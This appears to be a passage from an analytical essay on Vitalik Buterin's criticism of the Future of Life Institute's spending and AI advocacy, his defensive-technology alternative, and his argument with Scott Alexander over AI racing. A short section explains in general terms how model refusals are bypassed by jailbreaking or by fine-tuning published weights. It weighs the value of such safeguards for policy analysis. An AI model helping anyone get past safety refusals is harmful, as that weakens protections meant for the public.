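FLI was still funding its other subjects in 2024. It paid for research on nuclear war, possibly with as much as a third of its grants, and gave $1.5 million to a project that covers nuclear and biological risks along with AI. Improve the News, which has received $16.3 million from FLI and Lightcone, fits the "pro-epistemics" part of the roadmap.

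The spending figures also don't show that advocacy crowded out everything else. From 2021 to 2024, FLI spent about $26 million on its own work, including administration and some research contracts, and about $20 million on grants to outsiders, not counting the fellowships. All of FLI's own work through 2025, whether or not Buterin objected to it, cost about $45 million, far less than Malwa implied by writing that FLI "is now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in ways that make Buterin uncomfortable. Most of the gift was lost on investments, is still invested, or went to a recipient FLI hasn't named.

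FLI has a good reason for concentrating on AI, and Buterin accepts much of it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay from November, Buterin (2026) contrasted the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. If one risk on a list grows much faster than the others, a charity that moves money towards it is arguably still following the list.

But faster progress only justifies a change of subject. FLI could have responded by tripling its technical fellowships, but it ran advertisements instead. It argues that no amount of academic research will make a company stop racing if the company doesn't want to, while a law might. The weak point in its case is the comparison with the industry's budgets. A super PAC and its affiliates raised $125 million in half a year, so FLI can't win by outspending the companies. It has to rely on having the more popular message, and it isn't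 obvious how much money that requires.

### From a screening rule to one dominant company

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA from a sequence typed into a computer. A safeguard in the machine can compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and block any that match. AI developers do something similar when they train a model not to answer questions about making weapons.

People can get around a model's refusals in two main ways. They can *jailbreak* it, which means phrasing a request so that the model answers anyway, or *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little more until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning is easiest when the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can retrain it at home and the developer can't stop them.

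Buterin thinks this approach has bad consequences. A government that depends on refusals has a reason to forbid open models, since their refusals don't last. But a ban at home does little if a laboratory abroad releases an equally good model, so the government then has a reason to keep everyone else behind. In Buterin's version, quoted by Bitcoinist, "let's ban open-source AI" leads to "let's support one good-guy AI company to establish global dominance". He wrote that such approaches "VERY EASILY backfire" because they make the rest of the world your enemy.

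A government might be tempted to take each step in this chain, but it could refuse. It could require safeguards in the models that companies run on their own computers, leave open models alone and accept partial protection. But it might not stay that relaxed after a terrorist used an open model, and in that case Buterin's worry seems realistic.

FLI doesn't want the final outcome he describes. It asks for a ban on superintelligence that would bind every company, it has offered grants for preventing concentrations of power, and in November 2026 it publicised a statement condemning Anthropic, the company most often cast as the good guy. His claim about open models is more accurate. Licensing rules like those FLI favoured would probably be hardest on powerful open models, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A ban on superintelligence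 would also apply to open models if they became that capable. Buterin was describing where FLI's policies might lead, and he acknowledged that perhaps nobody at FLI intends that outcome.

Buterin's account of FLI's biosafety work must refer to its policy advice, because there is little sign that FLI has funded biosafety projects. The grants that FLI highlighted for 2022 and 2024 include none for screening DNA orders or for the pandemic defences he prefers.

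The evidence for a backlash is mixed. The AI industry has spent enormous sums on elections since 2025, and industry-backed groups have attacked the donors behind AI safety. But the groups' funders had billions of dollars at stake in keeping regulation light, and they would surely have fought stricter rules without any provocation from FLI. A million people, meanwhile, signed the declaration. So far, FLI's campaigns seem to have won more supporters than opponents, at least in the United States. Buterin was also thinking of other countries, where an American campaign about who may build powerful AI could look quite different.

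### Does fragility count against regulation?

A safeguard that people can bypass may still be worth having. Suppose ten people try to make a dangerous virus, nine give up when the synthesis machine blocks them, and early detection and good ventilation would contain half of any outbreaks. The machine's block alone would leave one serious outbreak, the other defences alone would leave five, and both together would leave an expected 0.5.

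The value of refusals depends on who the attackers are. Refusals stop amateurs, but a trained attacker may get past them every time. If one person in ten gets through, and that person also knows how to make a virus spread, the other nine were never much of a threat and the refusals reduced the danger by less than the share of people they stopped. The other defences work equally well against amateurs and trained attackers, which is a strong reason to build them but not a reason to remove the refusals, which take little effort to keep.

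Buterin's wording supports this reading, since he warned against "putting all your eggs into this strategy". He isn't opposed to regulation, and his earlier argument for it resembles FLI's. In a blog post from around the start of 2025, quoted by Bitcoinist at the time, he wrote that besides speeding up good technology, people "also have to slow down the bad", which means "passing powerful regulations that may make powerful people upset".

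His complaint about exemptions is harder to answer, because it applies to FLI's best success. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A rule like that still reduces the danger from companies, which build the most capable models. But if the rule ever becomes strict, the exempt agencies will have systems that nobody else is allowed to have. FLI can say in its defence that it campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. Neither FLI nor anyone else has found a way to get governments to bind themselves.

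### Defensive technology that anyone can use

Buterin calls his alternative *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration, though the d can also stand for decentralised or democratic. He introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, the investor who later gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. Andreessen had argued for more technology and freer markets. Buterin agreed that technology could make the future vastly better, but argued that its direction matters as much as its speed. He said that some inventions reduce the harm that others do, and that companies seeking profit won't automatically choose those. He was evidently on good terms with FLI at the time, because he thanked Jaan Tallinn, one of its five directors, for comments on the essay.

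Buterin's favourite examples are air filtration, early pandemic detection and secure hardware, meaning chips and devices that are hard to hack. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he wants the designs to be open source, so that anyone in the world can use them and no single body controls them.

Air filtration shows how this differs from a safeguard in an AI model. Suppose each person with a new airborne disease infects 1.5 others on average, so the outbreak grows. If filters in offices, schools and trains prevent 40 percent of infections, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. The filters work the same way whether the virus came from a bat, a government laboratory or a terrorist with a jailbroken chatbot. Nobody has to decide who is trustworthy, and there is no national security exemption.

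Buterin's larger political argument is that societies that are easy to defend, such as those on islands or in mountains, can be free and open, while those on an open plain have to conquer or be conquered. He thinks technology that helps defenders would make it easier for societies everywhere to be free and open.

This approach has some obvious problems. If each person infects three others, the same filters only reduce that to 1.8, and the disease keeps spreading. Fitting filters in millions of buildings takes many years, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Filters do nothing against diseases that spread through water or insects. Secure hardware would help against hackers, including AI ones, but it can't stop a company from building superintelligence, which is what FLI fears most. If AI systems design most of the world's defences by then, people would also have to trust those systems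 not to leave weaknesses.

So defensive technology can replace only some of what FLI asks for. It is a good response to engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, but it mostly delays the danger from superintelligence.

In his March post, Buterin said he had recently put about $40 million towards these goals, a large part of it for secure hardware. That is close to what FLI spent on its own work in five years. Better hardware also protects people who own ether and other cryptocurrency, including Buterin, so the spending isn't purely charitable, but he was open about the benefit to Ethereum's users. Balvi, his fund for work on airborne disease, received another $100 million when CryptoRelief returned part of his gift for India. If the two sums don't overlap, he has had about $140 million to spend on defensive technology, more than a quarter of what FLI raised from its tokens.

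### The argument with Scott Alexander

On 28 November 2026, Buterin returned to the danger of one dominant company, this time arguing with Scott Alexander, an American blogger whom Buterin has counted among his top five heroes since he was a teenager. Alexander had written a post against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that employees of a leading AI company who think it is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit immediately and tell governments and the media why.

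Alexander still wants a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, pointed out while criticising him. But he also wants to keep open a fallback called Plan C. In Buterin's summary, it goes like this:

1. Companies that care about *alignment*, meaning making AI share human values, race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
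3. They turn all their attention to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Buterin gave all his arguments "medium confidence". For his main one, he borrowed an idea from Alexander, who once called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is a symmetric weapon because it works just as well for bad people. Racing to build superintelligence also looks like a symmetric weapon, because any company can tell itself that it is the responsible one and must get there first. Buterin compared Plan C with an openly nationalistic plan for America to win the race, and wrote that the two are nearly the same in practice.

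EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises the essay's practical objections to Plan C. The plan assumes that alignment is possible and that the leader will stay in control under great pressure. If several careful companies adopted the plan, each might see the others' speed as a threat. Buterin also doubted that the gains would reach most of the world, because the leading companies' plans for sharing wealth focus on their own countries and give nobody else an enforceable claim.

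Some of his alternatives involve institutions as well as devices. One is a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each hold part of an advanced model's weights, so that no single organisation has all of them. He once protected his own cryptocurrency in a similar way, with two numbers on two pieces of paper. He also sympathises with laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that publish their weights, because they give other countries an alternative to depending on a few firms. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight to the list.

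*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. He wrote that he too prefers bargaining, and that his first choice is a pause that includes governments. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender, just as he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. Pace answered with a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In that case, Pace argued, the government ought to stop both groups.

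The two comparisons differ because the better side in one, a careful company building superintelligence, might itself endanger everyone, while Ukraine's army doesn't. Joining such a company could still make sense if it is much safer than its rivals and the extra help doesn't speed up the race.

An example with invented numbers shows how delicate this is. Suppose a careful company's AI would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless company's AI would have a 50 percent chance, and the careful company has a 40 percent chance of winning the race. The overall risk is 42 percent. If good people join the careful company and raise its chance of winning to 60 percent, the risk falls to 38 percent. But if their work also speeds up the race, leaving everyone less time for safety and raising both companies' risks by five percentage points, the overall risk is 43 percent, slightly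 higher than if they hadn't joined.

Buterin and FLI agree on this question. FLI had publicised the statement against Anthropic only ten days before his essay. They still disagree about open models. FLI wants nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe, whether or not they publish the weights. Buterin wants many people to have powerful models, and he is betting that defences will spread at least as fast as the ability to do harm. If the defences come too late, his approach could be more fragile than FLI's.

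### What FLI owes a donor who set no conditions

Buterin doesn't seem to have asked for any money back, and he probably has no legal right to it. FLI calls the gift unconditional. In accounting, a *condition* is something that has to happen before a charity is entitled to the money. For example, a donor might promise $1 million if the charity first raises $1 million from others. A donor *restriction* limits how the charity may spend money it already owns.

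A gift can therefore be unconditional and still restricted, so FLI's description doesn't quite settle whether Buterin's gift was restricted. FLI's audited accounts show no donor restrictions at the end of 2022, but nearly all the money had left FLI by then. Its Form 990 for 2021, when it still held more than $500 million, would be better evidence because the form lists assets with and without donor restrictions separately.

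The roadmap might legally restrict how FLI can use the gift. Under the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which nearly every state has adopted, the terms of a gift can come from a charity's written appeal as well as from the donor's letter. If FLI had asked Buterin in writing for money to buy air filters and he had given it in response, a court could hold FLI to that purpose. But a roadmap covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, peace and epistemics includes almost anything FLI might do. It would limit FLI only if it also committed FLI to particular methods or amounts. Neither side seems to have published the roadmap.

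A charity must use even an unrestricted donation for its own charitable purposes. FLI's directors could still lawfully switch from nuclear research to advertisements about AI, since both serve the purpose of reducing large-scale risks from technology.

When a charity breaks the terms of a gift, the state attorney general can normally sue, but the donor usually can't without having reserved that right. In a well-known case, a foundation that had given the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in health-related subjects sued after the university closed its nursing school. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the foundation had no right to sue because it hadn't reserved one when it made the gift.

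Donors who plan ahead can keep more control over how their gifts are used. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million to a foundation that would help Princeton University prepare graduate students for careers in government, and their family kept seats on its board. When the Robertsons' children decided that Princeton was neglecting this purpose, they sued, and in 2008 Princeton settled for about $90 million, including the family's legal costs. Buterin had no written purpose that narrow and no seat on any board.

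FLI still has good reasons to keep its independence. It wrote the roadmap before ChatGPT existed, and a charity that had stuck to a five-year-old plan since then would also deserve criticism. Giving a cryptocurrency founder a veto over its positions on AI would have helped its opponents, who already complain that one donor supplied nearly all the money. And a donor who wants control can ask for it before giving. Buterin may agree with much of this. According to EtherWorld, he said that giving money doesn't entitle a donor to a part in policy decisions, though no other report of the post includes the remark.

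The case for honouring the original pitch is partly moral and partly about future donors. Small charities get large gifts by describing what they will do, and donors give quickly and without lawyers when they can believe the description. If charities treat their pitches as sales talk, donors will write contracts like the Robertsons', and charities will lose the freedom that FLI values. Buterin's mistake about the amount strengthens his claim a little, since he would probably have asked many more questions before giving $500 million. It can also be used against him, because FLI has already committed more to outside grants and fellowships than the $10 million to $25 million he expected the whole gift to bring in. Some of those grants were for policy work he might not like, but he got at least the research funder he thought he was paying for.

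FLI could respect the pitch without giving Buterin a vote. It could publish the roadmap, show what it has spent on each part, and pay for some of the work it has neglected. Five percent of the assets Lightcone seems to have held at the end of 2024 would be almost $9 million, enough to fund a serious programme on clean indoor air or early detection of pandemics.
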